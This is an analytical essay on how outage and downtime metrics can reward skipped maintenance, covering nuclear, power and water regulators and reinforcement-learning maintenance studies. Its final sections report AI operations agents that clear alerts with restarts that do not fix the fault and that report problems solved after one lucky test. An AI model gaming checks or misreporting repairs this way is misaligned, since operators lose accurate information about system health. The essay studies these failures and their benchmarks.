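A power company's outage record, like a hospital's readmission rate, can improve when necessary work is not done. For example, the company might keep a transformer running instead of switching it off for servicing. A lot of maintenance requires downtime, because crews cannot safely open a live transformer or replace a valve in a pipe under pressure. A measure that counts all downtime therefore penalizes the operator for preventive maintenance as well as for failures.

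Suppose a transformer must be switched off for four hours of servicing a year. Without servicing, it will fail in its sixth year and be out for 30 hours. After five years, a serviced transformer has 20 hours of downtime and a neglected one has none. After six years, the totals are 24 and 30 hours. An annual downtime target would have favored neglect in each of the five years before the failure. The same delay between neglect and its consequences drives the capability trap.

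### The Maintenance Rule

Nuclear regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. The US Maintenance Rule, 10 CFR 50.65, took effect in July 1996. It requires nuclear plants to monitor whether their maintenance is effective, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Requirement for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants*. The rule covers safety equipment and some other equipment whose failure could shut down the reactor or disable a safety system.

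Plants must also adjust their maintenance programs where necessary to balance preventing failures against minimizing the time that equipment is out of service for monitoring or preventive maintenance (NRC, 1997). For example, a plant has to switch off its emergency pumps for servicing to help prevent failures, but overhauling them every month would keep them out of service too much of the time.

The rule also treats repeated failures differently from repeated maintenance. Plants look for failures that appropriate maintenance should have prevented. If a second failure has the same maintenance-related cause as the first, the plant has to consider setting goals for that equipment and monitoring it more closely. This approach is close to the counterfactual test for a repeat failure. Planned service does not trigger the requirement, however often it recurs.

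An early NRC review found that plants had reasonable plans for balancing downtime and reliability, but it did not evaluate how the plans worked in practice. The rule originally said that plants "should" consider all the equipment that was out of service at the same time, which NRC (1998) noted was not an obligation. A later provision required plants to assess and manage the risk from maintenance.

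Planned downtime does carry a real risk. In *Nuclear Maintenance*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, points out that plants increasingly service safety equipment while the reactor is running. A pump that has been taken apart cannot cool the reactor if an accident happens. The group accepts that the equipment may be more reliable afterward, so its argument supports limiting planned downtime but not eliminating it.

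### The old indicator for nuclear safety systems

In 2000 the NRC began to publish performance indicators for each plant. One of them, safety system unavailability, covered four systems, including the emergency generators. NEI (2001), a guideline from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, explains how plants calculated it. Each system has one or more "trains", which are sets of equipment such as a pump and its pipes. Apart from a correction for old faults, the formula for each train was:

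unavailability = (planned hours + unplanned hours + fault exposure hours) ÷ hours required

Planned hours included preventive maintenance and testing, and unplanned hours were mostly repairs. Fault exposure hours were the time when a train had failed but no one had noticed. The plant added up the hours over three years and averaged them across the trains in the system.

Suppose a plant needs an emergency generator to be ready for all 26,280 hours of a three-year period. The generator is out of service for 200 hours of planned work and 40 hours of repairs, and for another 100 hours it has failed without anyone detecting it. Its unavailability is 340 ÷ 26,280, or 1.3 percent. If the plant halves the planned work and nothing else changes, the figure improves to 0.9 percent.

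NEI recognized that planned work "can have a net beneficial effect" by reducing the other two kinds of downtime. It counted the planned hours anyway, because the train was unavailable when the plant might need it. When nobody knew when a train had failed, plants estimated the undetected downtime as half the time since the last successful test. By late 2001 they reported that estimate only as a comment and left it out of the score. A plant that skipped maintenance could therefore avoid the planned hours, while some of the resulting failures would add only their repair time.

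Two features of the indicator limited this incentive. Hours out of service did not count when the plant did not need the train, so an operator could often service it during a reactor shutdown instead of skipping the work. Plants could also exclude one planned overhaul of each train per operating cycle if they had calculated the risk and found it small.

The overhaul exemption had rules to stop plants from relabelling other repairs as overhauls. If workers found a fault that would have stopped the train from doing its job, the extra repair time was not exempt. A major rebuild after an unexpected failure of this kind could not qualify as an overhaul. A plant could do other work during an overhaul only if it did not make the outage longer.

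### Why the NRC replaced it

The Mitigating Systems Performance Index replaced the old indicator in April 2006. The reasons the NRC gives for the change in its documents do not include a wish to stop discouraging maintenance.

At a 2002 meeting recorded in NRC's *Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Plant Operations*, staff listed the problems with the old indicator. It used the functions in a plant's original design instead of those that mattered most for risk, and it applied the same thresholds to very different plants. It did not account properly for equipment that failed when needed. Fault exposure hours could exaggerate one failure so much that the indicator could not show further decline. When a cooling system failed, the indicator also counted the downtime against every system that the cooling system served.

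NRC's *Mitigating Systems Performance Index Verification* (2006), written for inspectors, lists four similar weaknesses. NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results*, a report on a trial at 20 reactors, adds that plants had to track the same data in three ways because definitions were inconsistent. None of these lists mentions discouraged maintenance.

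The trial report describes the right amount of maintenance as a benefit of the new index, because too little makes equipment unreliable and too much causes excessive downtime. The designers understood this trade-off, but that is not evidence that the old indicator had led any plant to neglect its equipment.

### How the new index treats planned work

The new index has two parts, which the plant adds together:

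index = effect of changes in downtime + effect of changes in reliability

Both parts compare the plant's recent record with a baseline, then weight the difference by how much it affects the risk of damage to the reactor core. The baseline for planned downtime came from the plant's own record in 2002–2004, so a plant is not penalized for continuing its usual maintenance. The baseline is normally fixed but can change if the plant changes its approach to preventive maintenance.

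Suppose the plant in the earlier example again cuts 100 hours of planned work, which reduces the generator's downtime by 0.38 percent of the period. If the cut also raises the chance of a failed start from 0.5 to 1.0 percent, the net loss is 0.12 percentage points. The two changes deserve about the same weight, because the plant has no generator whether it is down for maintenance or fails to start. The old indicator would probably have shown an improvement, while the new index, calculated accurately, shows a decline.

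However, the plant has to estimate reliability from very few failures. If it starts the generator once a month, it will make 36 attempts in three years, and the change would cause an average of only 0.18 extra failures. In about five out of six cases, there would be no extra failure, and the new index would record the reduced downtime but not the loss of reliability. The new index corrects the logic of the old indicator, but there is still a delay between neglect and failure.

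The trial report warned that an unusually long planned outage in the baseline years could set the baseline too high, which would allow the plant extra downtime later. Inspectors therefore calculated the baseline hours independently and compared samples of the plants' figures with operating logs and maintenance records.

In March 2004, NRC staff decided to abandon the index, according to NRC's *Review and Evaluation of the MSPI Pilot Program* (2004). They estimated that these checks would initially take about 200 hours of inspection at a site with two reactors, and worried that the public would find the calculations hard to follow. The NRC introduced the index anyway, describing it as a better account of how each system contributes to a plant's safety and again not mentioning discouraged maintenance (NRC, 2006).

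### How electricity companies measure outages

Electricity regulators need simpler measures, because they are judging service to thousands or millions of customers. The two most common are the System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI) and the System Average Interruption Frequency Index (SAIFI):

SAIDI = total minutes without power, added up over all customers ÷ number of customers

SAIFI = total number of customer interruptions ÷ number of customers

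In the example below, a company with 10,000 customers has one fault during the year and one planned outage to replace old poles.

| Event | Customers affected | Minutes each | SAIDI | SAIFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A line falls in a storm | 2,000 | 90 | 18 | 0.20 |
| A crew replaces old poles | 500 | 240 | 12 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 30 | 0.25 |

Suppose a power company expects its average customer to lose power for 30 minutes this year, including 12 minutes while it replaces old poles to prevent later faults. The regulator sets a limit of 35 minutes for planned and unplanned outages combined. If a storm then raises the unplanned total from 18 minutes to 26, replacing the poles will bring the overall total to 38 and break the limit. If the company waits until next year, it will comply, but the old poles will stay in place through another winter.

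### New Zealand's separate limits

New Zealand's regulator, the Commerce Commission, treats planned and unplanned outages separately. The Commission's *Attachment E Setting quality standards and incentives* (2024) explains that under a combined limit, a company with more faults than it expected might put off planned work to stay within the limit, even if the work would make the network more reliable. The Commission also considers planned outages less inconvenient, because customers can prepare for them.

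The two kinds of outage have different limits:

| | Unplanned outages | Planned outages |
|---|---|---|
| When the Commission checks the limit | Every year | Once, after five years |
| How it sets the limit | Ten-year average plus two standard deviations, a measure of normal variation | Twice the average of the past seven years |
| Largest change from the previous limit | 5 percent | 10 percent |

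A five-year limit lets a company replace many poles in one year and few in the next. The Commission acknowledges that a company could also have excessive planned outages for years before facing enforcement. A separate scheme that adjusts companies' revenue each year gives them an earlier reason to keep planned outages short.

The unplanned limit is much stricter, and there is some evidence that breaches of it reflect poor work. Four of 15 companies exceeded their limit on outage minutes at least once between 2021 and 2024. The Commission reports that when it has investigated such breaches, it has often found that the company failed to follow good industry practice. It had found no breach in the previous regulatory period that was due only to random variation.

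Wellington Electricity, which serves the capital, objected to the limit on planned outages, saying that a limit based on past outages has no connection to the work a network will need. It expected to do more construction as customers switched from other fuels to electricity, and proposed linking the limit to planned spending. The Commission replied that it could not see how to apply this reliably to other companies with the data available. By 2024 Wellington Electricity had used only half of its allowance for planned outages for the years so far, and no company had used more than 63 percent of its allowance for outage minutes. The limits therefore seemed unlikely to hold back much maintenance, although a large construction program could change that.

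### Planned outages before and after the change

The Commission's figures allow a rough comparison over time. The old planned limits were three times a company's average over ten years. Before the 10 percent cap is applied, the new limits are twice its average over a more recent seven years. Dividing each limit by its multiple, and then by five years, gives the average planned minutes per customer per year.

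| Company | Earlier ten-year average | Recent seven-year average | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora Energy | 65 | 182 | 178% |
| Vector Lines | 39 | 86 | 121% |
| Orion NZ | 13 | 24 | 80% |
| Powerco | 52 | 86 | 68% |
| EA Networks | 92 | 118 | 29% |

The average rose at all 16 companies, with the largest increase at Aurora and the smallest at EA Networks. We would expect this if separate limits had made companies more willing to switch off the power for maintenance.

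But the comparison cannot show that the separate limits were responsible, because they began in April 2020 and the recent seven-year period includes several years before that. Planned outages also depend on whether crews work on lines while the power is on. If a company stops doing so for safety reasons, its planned minutes will rise even if it does the same maintenance. The Commission says companies materially changed how they carried out planned work, and that some planned outages make up for past underspending. A better test would count the poles and cables that companies replaced.

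### Britain's incentive scheme

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, runs an Interruptions Incentive Scheme that financially rewards or penalizes local network companies according to how many customers lose power and for how long. Ofgem's *RIIO-ED2 Sector Methodology Consultation* (2020) considered planned interruptions separately from the targets for unplanned ones. The scheme has long given planned interruptions half the weight of unplanned ones, on the grounds that customers who have notice suffer less.

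Ofgem's *ED annual report 2024 2025* (2026) describes "more mixed results" under the scheme than under several other incentives in the first two years of the current price controls. It also raises concerns about how quickly companies are replacing fluid-filled cables, which Ofgem treats as an environmental issue. The overall interruptions result cannot show whether companies are doing enough maintenance, because a company can improve it for a while by postponing planned work, even though planned interruptions count at half weight.

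### Notice, partial weights and audits

Customers still lose power during a planned outage. A shop may have to close for the afternoon, and someone who uses medical equipment at home needs backup power. If planned outages did not count at all, a power company would have less reason to finish quickly, bring in a generator or do several jobs during the same outage.

Giving planned minutes a partial weight keeps some of the pressure to limit planned outages. Suppose replacing an old cable requires 12 minutes of planned SAIDI but prevents faults that would have added 10 minutes. If all minutes count equally, the job makes the company's score two minutes worse. If planned minutes count half, the score improves by four minutes. The half weight is appropriate if customers mind a planned minute about half as much as an unplanned one. If they mind it almost as much, the half weight will encourage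 some planned outages that bother customers more than the faults they prevent.

In New Zealand, planned outage minutes count at half weight toward the planned SAIDI limit only if the outage is "notified." Every planned outage requires 24 hours' notice, but a notified one must meet additional requirements, including a stated time window and information about where to find updates.

Many companies responded. Between 2021 and 2024, the notified share of planned outage minutes in the companies' scores rose from 5 to 93 percent at OtagoNet and from zero to 59 percent at Alpine Energy, while EA Networks and Network Tasman stayed at zero. The figures are good evidence that most companies changed how they notify customers, or at least how they record those notices, but they do not show a change in maintenance.

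The half weight also makes the planned limits much looser. The Commission calculates each limit from full minutes, then counts each notified minute as half. If Vector notified customers of every planned outage, it could switch off the average customer for about 1,290 minutes over five years without breaching the limit, roughly three times its recent rate. The limit would therefore do little to stop excessive planned outages, and would leave most of that work to the annual revenue scheme.

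An exempt or discounted category also gives companies a reason to relabel outages. The notice requirement makes it difficult to relabel storm outages, because a company cannot give 24 hours' notice of a storm. But suppose a crew finds a cracked insulator that might fail at any time. If the crew switches off the line immediately, the outage counts as unplanned, whereas waiting a day to warn customers makes it planned. Waiting is sensible when the risk of failure is low, but the metric rewards it even when the risk is high enough to make waiting dangerous.

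Checking records can catch falsely labeled outages. New Zealand requires companies to identify notified outages in their internal systems. Its current rules, in the Commerce Commission's *Electricity Distribution Services Default Price-Quality Path Determination 2025* (2026), provide for an independent auditor's report on the annual compliance statement and a director's certificate for reports on planned interruptions. An auditor can check when a company sent its warnings, but would need more than the records to decide whether the crew should have waited, because that takes engineering knowledge.

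### Water in England and Wales

Water companies face a similar problem, but most of their pipes are underground and hard to inspect. Since its 2014 price review, Ofwat, the economic regulator for England and Wales, has judged companies largely on outcomes such as leakage and interruptions to supply. The companies choose their own methods, so they can look for cheaper ones, but pipes that are close to failure can still produce good results today.

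Ofwat's measure of supply interruptions averages the minutes lost over all properties. It counts both planned and unplanned interruptions, but only those that last at least three hours. Shutting off 1,000 homes for four hours to replace a valve adds 240,000 minutes to a company's total, while doing the same job in two sessions of two hours adds none. The threshold therefore rewards quick or divided work, which may be better for customers, but the measure still penalizes longer jobs that cannot be split.

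The Independent Water Commission, a review for the UK and Welsh governments led by the former central banker Jon Cunliffe, found in July 2025 that water companies and regulators did not know enough about the condition of the industry's assets. Regulators relied heavily on measures such as burst mains and collapsed sewers, which reveal a problem only after something has broken. The Commission recommended that companies map their assets and assess their health, and that regulators set forward-looking standards for resilience.

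These findings support checking the condition of assets as well as the service customers receive. They do not show that counting planned interruptions caused the neglect, because spending limits and the companies' own financial decisions could also have contributed.

The government agreed to abolish Ofwat and combine water regulation in a single body. Its January 2026 white paper proposed that the new regulator have a chief engineer and regularly check infrastructure, similar to Britain's annual roadworthiness test for cars. Such a check could find a corroded pipe while customers still have water, when an interruptions score would show no problem.

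## When letting a machine fail gives the better score

An engineer who finds a corroded pipe must decide whether to repair it now or wait. Researchers are using reinforcement learning to train software to make such decisions. The program tries actions, receives scores and gradually learns which actions score best. At each step, it observes the state of the machines, such as how much life each has left. It then chooses an action, such as servicing one machine or doing nothing, and incurs a cost. Training adjusts the program's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to reduce the total cost.

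Most of these methods discount later costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, the program plans 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100 steps ahead. This distance is called the discount horizon.

### Six bearings and one repair crew

*Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with other ways of scheduling maintenance, using records of six bearings that ran until they failed. The bearings lasted between 515 and 2,803 steps of ten seconds each.

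In the simulation, all six bearings run side by side for 8,000 steps. One crew can service one bearing per step, and a serviced bearing is as good as new. The crew cannot service a failed bearing, which stays out of use until the end. A working bearing costs 1 per step to run, a service costs 25, and each failure carries a one-time penalty, which the researchers varied from 100 to 10,000.

They tested four methods:

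- A planner searches 20 steps ahead for the cheapest schedule with no failures, carries out the first action, and then plans again.
- A threshold rule services bearings that have less than a quarter of their life left.
- DQN (deep Q-network) learns to estimate the future cost of each action and picks the cheapest.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) learns by making small changes to the probability of each action.

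DQN and PPO here are small neural networks trained only for this task, unlike language-model agents.

The planner had no failures and a total cost of 49,176, whatever the penalty. The threshold rule also prevented every failure, but it cost 231,336. Running six bearings for 8,000 steps costs 48,000, and each service adds 24 (the fee of 25, minus the running cost saved during that step). The planner therefore performed 49 services and the threshold rule 7,639, or nearly one per step. This makes the rule a weak benchmark, since servicing each bearing just once whenever it reached a quarter of its life would have taken about 65 services.

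The table shows the results for the two learning methods when a serviced bearing repeats its original lifetime exactly. The last column, which is not in the study, gives the cost of doing no maintenance.

| Failure penalty | DQN cost | DQN failures | PPO cost | PPO failures | Cost of no maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,134 | 6.0 | 15,918 | 5.2 | 8,134 |
| 500 | 10,534 | 6.0 | 32,973 | 3.4 | 10,534 |
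| 1,000 | 13,534 | 6.0 | 25,330 | 5.1 | 13,534 |
| 5,000 | 37,534 | 6.0 | 47,427 | 2.6 | 37,534 |
| 10,000 | 66,856 | 5.7 | 54,780 | 1.2 | 67,534 |

DQN learned to do almost no maintenance. PPO did more and had fewer failures, but its cost was higher than DQN's at every penalty up to 5,000. The pattern was similar when serviced bearings had random lifetimes.

### Were the failures too far away?

Lee and colleagues suggest that DQN neglected the bearings because the failures lay far beyond its discount horizon. A penalty hundreds of steps away would then count for less than the 25 deducted for a service today. They call this explanation plausible but unproven, and list other possible causes, including the way the program explores.

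The explanation is unconvincing because DQN had data on how much life each bearing had left, so it could wait until a failure was near instead of deciding hundreds of steps ahead. Ten steps before a failure, a penalty of 5,000 still counts as about 4,500, far more than the cost of a service.

A longer horizon made little difference either. With a discount factor of 0.999, a penalty of 10,000 counts as about 600 even when the failure is 2,803 steps away. DQN still let an average of 5.3 bearings fail.

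Discounting should have encouraged last-minute maintenance, because it also reduces the future cost of running a bearing. At a discount factor of 0.99, servicing a bearing just before it fails and then keeping it running has a discounted cost of about 125. Under DQN's training objective, maintenance therefore scored better than failure at every penalty in the study except 100.

### A failed bearing costs nothing to run

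The cost formula offers a better explanation, although Lee and colleagues do not make this argument. A failed bearing stops incurring running costs, and the formula charges nothing for its lost output. The six bearings last a combined 7,534 steps without maintenance, so total neglect costs:

7,534 + 6 × failure penalty

At a penalty of 100 this gives 8,134, and at 5,000 it gives 37,534, which are exactly DQN's costs. The planner's 49,176 is higher mainly because its bearings keep running. Neglect costs less than the planner's schedule until the penalty reaches (49,176 − 7,534) ÷ 6, or about 6,940.

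No schedule could have beaten neglect at any of the four lower penalties. Before counting the failure penalty, keeping even the longest-lived bearing running would cost about 5,200 more than abandoning it. DQN had found the cheapest solution under this scoring, but a factory owner who needed the bearings would not want it.

The result changes if the formula counts lost output. Suppose a failed bearing adds 1 per step to the total, the same as a working one. Neglect then totals 48,000 plus the six penalties, and the planner's schedule scores better once the penalty exceeds 196.

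DQN trained on discounted costs, yet its results closely match the total cost, possibly because of how the researchers chose the final program. They saved a copy every 200 training episodes and kept the one with the lowest undiscounted total cost. At penalties up to 5,000, this method would favor a copy that neglected every bearing over one that had learned to maintain them.

At a penalty of 10,000, however, neglect costs 67,534 and the planner's schedule costs 49,176, so DQN's 66,856 was a poor undiscounted score. Maintenance was better under DQN's discounted objective too, so DQN must also have had trouble learning.

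Random exploration may be part of the reason. Late in training, DQN took a random action in one step out of 20, and most of the available actions were services, so each working bearing would receive a random service about every 140 steps. Even the shortest-lived bearing would have only about a 2.5 percent chance of reaching the end of its life without one, so training would have included few of the failures DQN needed to prevent. The researchers tested DQN without these random services.

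The study is small, with six bearings, three training runs per setting and no statistical tests, so some of the differences between PPO's results may be chance. Every method also had access to the bearings' true condition, which real maintenance software has to estimate. The planner had to avoid failures, while the learning programs were only penalized for them, so the study does not show that planning is better at the same task. The planner needed about 90 minutes per simulation, while the trained programs took ten seconds or less.

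### Larger penalties and forced maintenance

Lee and colleagues tried two ways to reduce failures. In one, they multiplied the failure penalty by ten during training but kept the original penalty for evaluation. With DQN, all six bearings still failed at every penalty up to 5,000. At 10,000, DQN's failures dropped from 5.7 to 4.7, while PPO's rose slightly, from 1.2 to 1.5. If they also used the original penalty to choose among saved copies of the models, that could have undone some of the effect of the larger training penalty.

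The other method was a rule against doing nothing when a working bearing had less than a quarter of its life left. At a penalty of 5,000, the rule eliminated PPO's failures but raised its cost from 47,427 to 58,846. At a penalty of 10,000, PPO still had 1.1 failures and its cost rose to 73,921.

The rule did much less for DQN. At a penalty of 100, five bearings still failed and the cost rose from 8,134 to 33,703. The rule required the crew to service a bearing, but not necessarily the worn one. The cost exactly matches a policy of servicing the longest-lived bearing 853 times and letting the other five fail:

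12,731 in running costs + 853 × 24 for services + 5 × 100 in penalties = 33,703

The timing fits too. If the other five bearings receive no service, at least one of them is close to failure during 850 steps, and the longest-lived bearing needs three more services later. Lee and colleagues do not report which bearings the crew serviced, so this is an inference, but coincidence seems unlikely. A rule that requires only activity can produce hundreds of pointless services while neglected machines fail.

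### Average cost instead of discounted cost

Lee and colleagues suggest average-reward learning as one way to remove the bias they attribute to discounting. The program continually estimates its average reward per step and learns which actions do better than that average, without discounting future rewards. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) describes this approach as particularly useful for tasks that keep returning to the same states, as a machine does when it wears out and is renewed.

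The evidence Lee and colleagues cite comes from wireless networks. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Radio Resource Management*, Yang, Yang and Shen (2025) trained a program to divide radio capacity among groups of users. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 increased the total reward from 10.5 to 15.7, but setting it to 1, which removes the discount, made training unstable. An average-reward method did 15 percent better than the discounted method at 0.99.

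The same change would not correct the costs in the bearing study. With a failure penalty of 5,000, neglect has an average cost of 4.7 per step, compared with 6.1 for the planner's schedule. If the simulation never ended, the average cost of neglect would fall toward zero whatever the size of the penalty, because the program would incur six penalties and no further costs. An average-reward method that learned perfectly would therefore let every bearing fail.

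Other maintenance models avoid this problem by assigning higher costs to failed machines. *Dynamic Repair and Maintenance of Heterogeneous Machines Dispersed on a Network* (Tian and Shone, 2026) models one repairer who travels between several machines. Each machine costs more as it deteriorates and costs the most once it has failed, so leaving it broken always adds to the total. The paper's program minimizes the long-run average cost, using a simpler rule unless there is enough evidence that another action is better. In simulations, it performed close to optimally.

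In Koutas and Straub's *Leaf It to Renewal* (2025), a new part immediately replaces a failed one. The long-run cost is:

cost per unit of time = average cost of a replacement ÷ average time between replacements

Letting a part fail can still be right in this model. Suppose an engineer can replace a part only every ten days, and it will fail on day 19. Replacing it on day 10 at a cost of 1 averages 0.10 per day. Letting it fail averages 0.08 per day if a failure costs 1.5, but 0.21 if a failure costs 4. The better choice depends on the cost of a failure and how much of the part's life early replacement would waste. The engineer can't save money by leaving the machine broken.

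*Risk or Replace* (Moradi, Drent and colleagues, 2026) also combines replacement, failure and operating costs in one long-run average. It proves that, as lifetimes and costs grow relative to the time between decisions, a policy that must estimate hidden differences between components can perform arbitrarily close to one that is given them.

### Setting a limit on violations

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the program a limit as well as a score. For example, the program might have to minimize cost while allowing no more than one failure a year on average. Many methods enforce the limit with an adjustable penalty, which rises during training when the program exceeds the limit and falls when it complies. The designer then has to choose an acceptable number of failures rather than guess the right penalty.

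*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight such methods on a simulated plant with three compressors. The program can run each compressor, service it, or buy the product from outside at a higher price, so a stopped compressor costs money. The program commits a violation if it runs a compressor too long without maintenance, services one too soon after its last service, or fails to meet demand.

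The two methods with the lowest operating cost, 274, had a violation score of 11,461. TRPOLag had an operating cost of 1,273 but a violation score of 20, within the researchers' limit of 25. Constrained learning can therefore work on this task, but giving a program a limit does not ensure that it will stay within it.

In the version without random breakdowns, even the researchers' ranking put the two methods with violations of 11,461 at the top, although they were among the three with the most violations. The ranking scaled cost and violations to the same range, then favored methods that did best across the widest range of trade-offs between them. Ramanujam and colleagues warn that this scaling can hide large differences in violations. Operators who cannot accept failures should exclude methods that break the limit before comparing costs.

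### Rewards that discourage early or frequent work

Designers often penalize early maintenance deliberately, because replacing a part too soon wastes some of its life. *Interpretable Hidden Markov Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hierarchical Framework for Predictive Maintenance* (2022) uses a formula that divides the cost of replacing an engine by its age. Suppose a replacement costs 100, a failure adds 1,000, and an engine will fail after 200 cycles. Replacing it at 50 cycles costs 2.0 per cycle, replacing it at 199 costs 0.5, and letting it fail costs 5.5. The formula favors waiting, but a replacement scores worse than a failure only in the first 18 cycles.

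*Sequential Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Predictive Maintenance* (Chen and Liu, 2025) also rewards longer gaps between inspections. One program decides when to replace an aircraft engine and another decides when to inspect it next. Early in training, the inspection program set long gaps, but these led to more failures, which carry a large penalty in the joint score. It then shortened the gaps slightly.

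In a comparison on 130 engines, the two programs averaged 32.5 cycles between inspections and had no failures, while a method that inspected every 30 cycles had two. In ten repeated tests on the same set of engines, Chen and Liu's method averaged 0.5 failures, so the result of no failures was partly luck. The study still shows that rewarding fewer inspections need not cause many failures if the score also penalizes failure heavily. But these inspections only provide information, so skipping one does not make the engine wear faster, as skipping lubrication might.

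The size of the penalty for maintenance also matters. *Reinforcement Learning based Condition-oriented Maintenance Scheduling for Flow Line Systems* (2021) scales it down because the program might otherwise wait to avoid it. It also penalizes the program for waiting while a machine is broken. DQN programs do not always learn to neglect maintenance. *A Maintenance Planning Framework using Online and Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) penalizes delaying maintenance, and its DQN program had the lowest failure probability of the methods compared across 16 pipes.

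A program can also skip maintenance because its current goal gives it no reason to preserve a machine. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) gives an example in which machinery for building electric cars will break unless an agent stops production to maintain it. A safety feature makes the agent ignore the possibility that people will later change its goals, so it does not preserve machinery that it would need only after such a change. The agent has perfect knowledge, so faulty learning does not cause the neglect, and changing the agent's reward function restores the maintenance.

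### Adding a charge for repeat visits

The bearing study has no metric that penalizes repeat work, so a service carries the same penalty of 25 whether the crew last visited the bearing 10 steps ago or 1,000. Suppose the score added a further penalty for each service, counted over a window long enough to include all 49 of the planner's services. The crew cannot return to a failed bearing, just as a hospital cannot readmit a patient who has died, so neglect would never incur the added penalty.

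The table shows how high the failure penalty must be before the planner's schedule costs less than neglect.

| Extra charge per service | Using the study's costs | If a failed bearing also costs 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,940 | 196 |
| 25 | 7,145 | 400 |
| 100 | 7,757 | 1,013 |

With the study's costs, neglect already has such a large advantage that the charge adds little. The charge matters much more once the score includes lost output. For example, with a failure penalty of 500 and no charge, maintenance is cheaper than neglect, but a charge of 100 per service makes neglect cheaper.

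*Markov Decision Process Approximation Methods for Water Distribution Network Inspection and Maintenance* (2026), a study of water pipes in the US Virgin Islands, describes the same effect. It multiplies the cost of maintenance by an adjustable weight. When maintenance costs dominate, the best policy tends to postpone repairs and keep operating a degraded network.

A penalty on visits could still be useful when a schedule includes a lot of unnecessary work. The threshold rule made 7,639 services when 49 were enough, so a penalty would give its designers a good reason to revise it. But the planner's schedule had almost nothing to cut, because keeping all six bearings running requires about 48 services.

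## AI operations agents: cleared alerts, lasting repairs and standing duties

An operations agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that diagnoses and repairs running computer services. It has far more options than the programs in the bearing study, which could only choose which bearing to service. If it receives an alert that customers cannot log in, it can search the logs, test possible causes, and then restart a program, change a setting or undo a recent release.

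Research systems rarely have this much freedom. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 systems that use language models. Fourteen only assisted a person, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could change a running service. Neither had evidence from a controlled trial in production. The review leaves out products known only from marketing, so companies may already give their agents more authority.

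Most of what researchers know about operations agents comes from tests in which they break a service on purpose and ask an agent to fix it.

### Clearing an alert without fixing the fault

An alert can stop even though the fault remains. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a new release of a payment service stores data in memory without any limit. Payments slow down, and the checkout program worsens the slowdown by retrying them. Restarting the service empties its memory and may speed up payments for a while, but the memory then starts to fill again. Undoing the release removes the cause.

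ITBench, a set of test problems from IBM, counts an incident as mitigated when its alert clears. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *SREGym* that a program that keeps restarting components can clear the alert in 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems, a score of 44 percent, without diagnosing or fixing the defect.

This was partly due to the test environment, where some of the artificial faults did not survive a restart. A wrong setting or a failing disk usually does, so restarting would often fail on a real service. Even so, a score based on the alert is the same whether a restart ended the problem or postponed it.

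SREGym, which has 90 problems, instead checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy. Clark and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model, which repaired between 40 and 79 percent of the failures. When agents misdiagnosed the cause, they still repaired the failure in 22 to 62 percent of cases. Some recognized a symptom and applied a familiar remedy, while others noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else.

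Agents that had found the cause of a failure repaired it only 68 to 89 percent of the time, which limits what a diagnosis test can show about repairs. Artificial Analysis and IBM (2026) launched one such test, ITBench-AA, in May, when the leading models scored below 50 percent.

### Testing whether a repair lasts

A durability check tests whether a repair still holds some time later or after a restart. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) compared 12 earlier tests of operations agents and found that only one included an explicit durability check. They built their own test around such a check.

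Incident-Arena has 20 tasks. Each one runs a complete application, such as an online shop or a workplace chat service, and introduces one or more faults while simulated customers keep using it. The agent has an hour to repair the service. Its work must then pass two gates:

1. The outcome gate measures errors, speed and successful requests for three minutes after the agent has stopped.
2. The safety gate restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, then checks that the repair is still in place. It also checks that the agent made only permitted changes and left protected data intact.

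The agent cannot see these checks. Fu and colleagues ran ten combinations of model and agent software at every available level of reasoning effort, for a total of 3,000 attempts.

| | Passed the safety gate | Failed the safety gate |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the outcome gate | 1,139 | 990 |
| Failed the outcome gate | 246 | 625 |

Of all attempts, 71 percent passed the outcome gate and 38 percent passed both gates. The best combination, at its best setting, passed about 64 percent.

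Not all of the 990 attempts in the top right cell were temporary repairs, because the safety gate also fails agents that make forbidden changes. Of the 1,948 failures that Fu and colleagues classify, 782 (40 percent) involved a change that was in place when the agent finished but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. Many of these attempts had other problems too. When each failure is counted under only one category, about 517 (27 percent of the total) are repairs that did not last.

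These shares are approximate because the paper's totals differ slightly. The gate results imply 1,861 failures instead of 1,948. With either total, temporary repairs are common enough that a test without a durability check would substantially overstate how well agents perform.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with 12 other tasks. Agents passed 91.5 percent of the checks on whether a service worked, 80.9 percent of those on durability, and 38.9 percent of those on cleaning up afterward. Each kind of check covered a different mix of tasks, and only two tasks supplied the cleanup figure, so the differences between the figures are imprecise.

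In a network task, an agent could correct a setting on the running machine without saving it, so a restart would bring the fault back. In another task, agents often restored a data service but left a marker showing that the incident was still open. Only 1 of 54 checks for that marker passed. Gao and colleagues attribute such failures to agents stopping at a visible sign of success.

A quick test after a repair can also mislead. Fu and colleagues created a version of one task in which a separate process reintroduced the database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent tested the database during a brief moment when it worked and reported that it had solved the problem. The outcome gate marked all 11 as failures.

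### When further work does harm

The Incident-Arena results also offer some support for discouraging repeat work. In 1,638 attempts, the agent made every change in the reference solution, yet 41 percent of those attempts still failed. Some agents stopped before the service had recovered. Others made a further change that broke something, such as raising a limit beyond its safe range.

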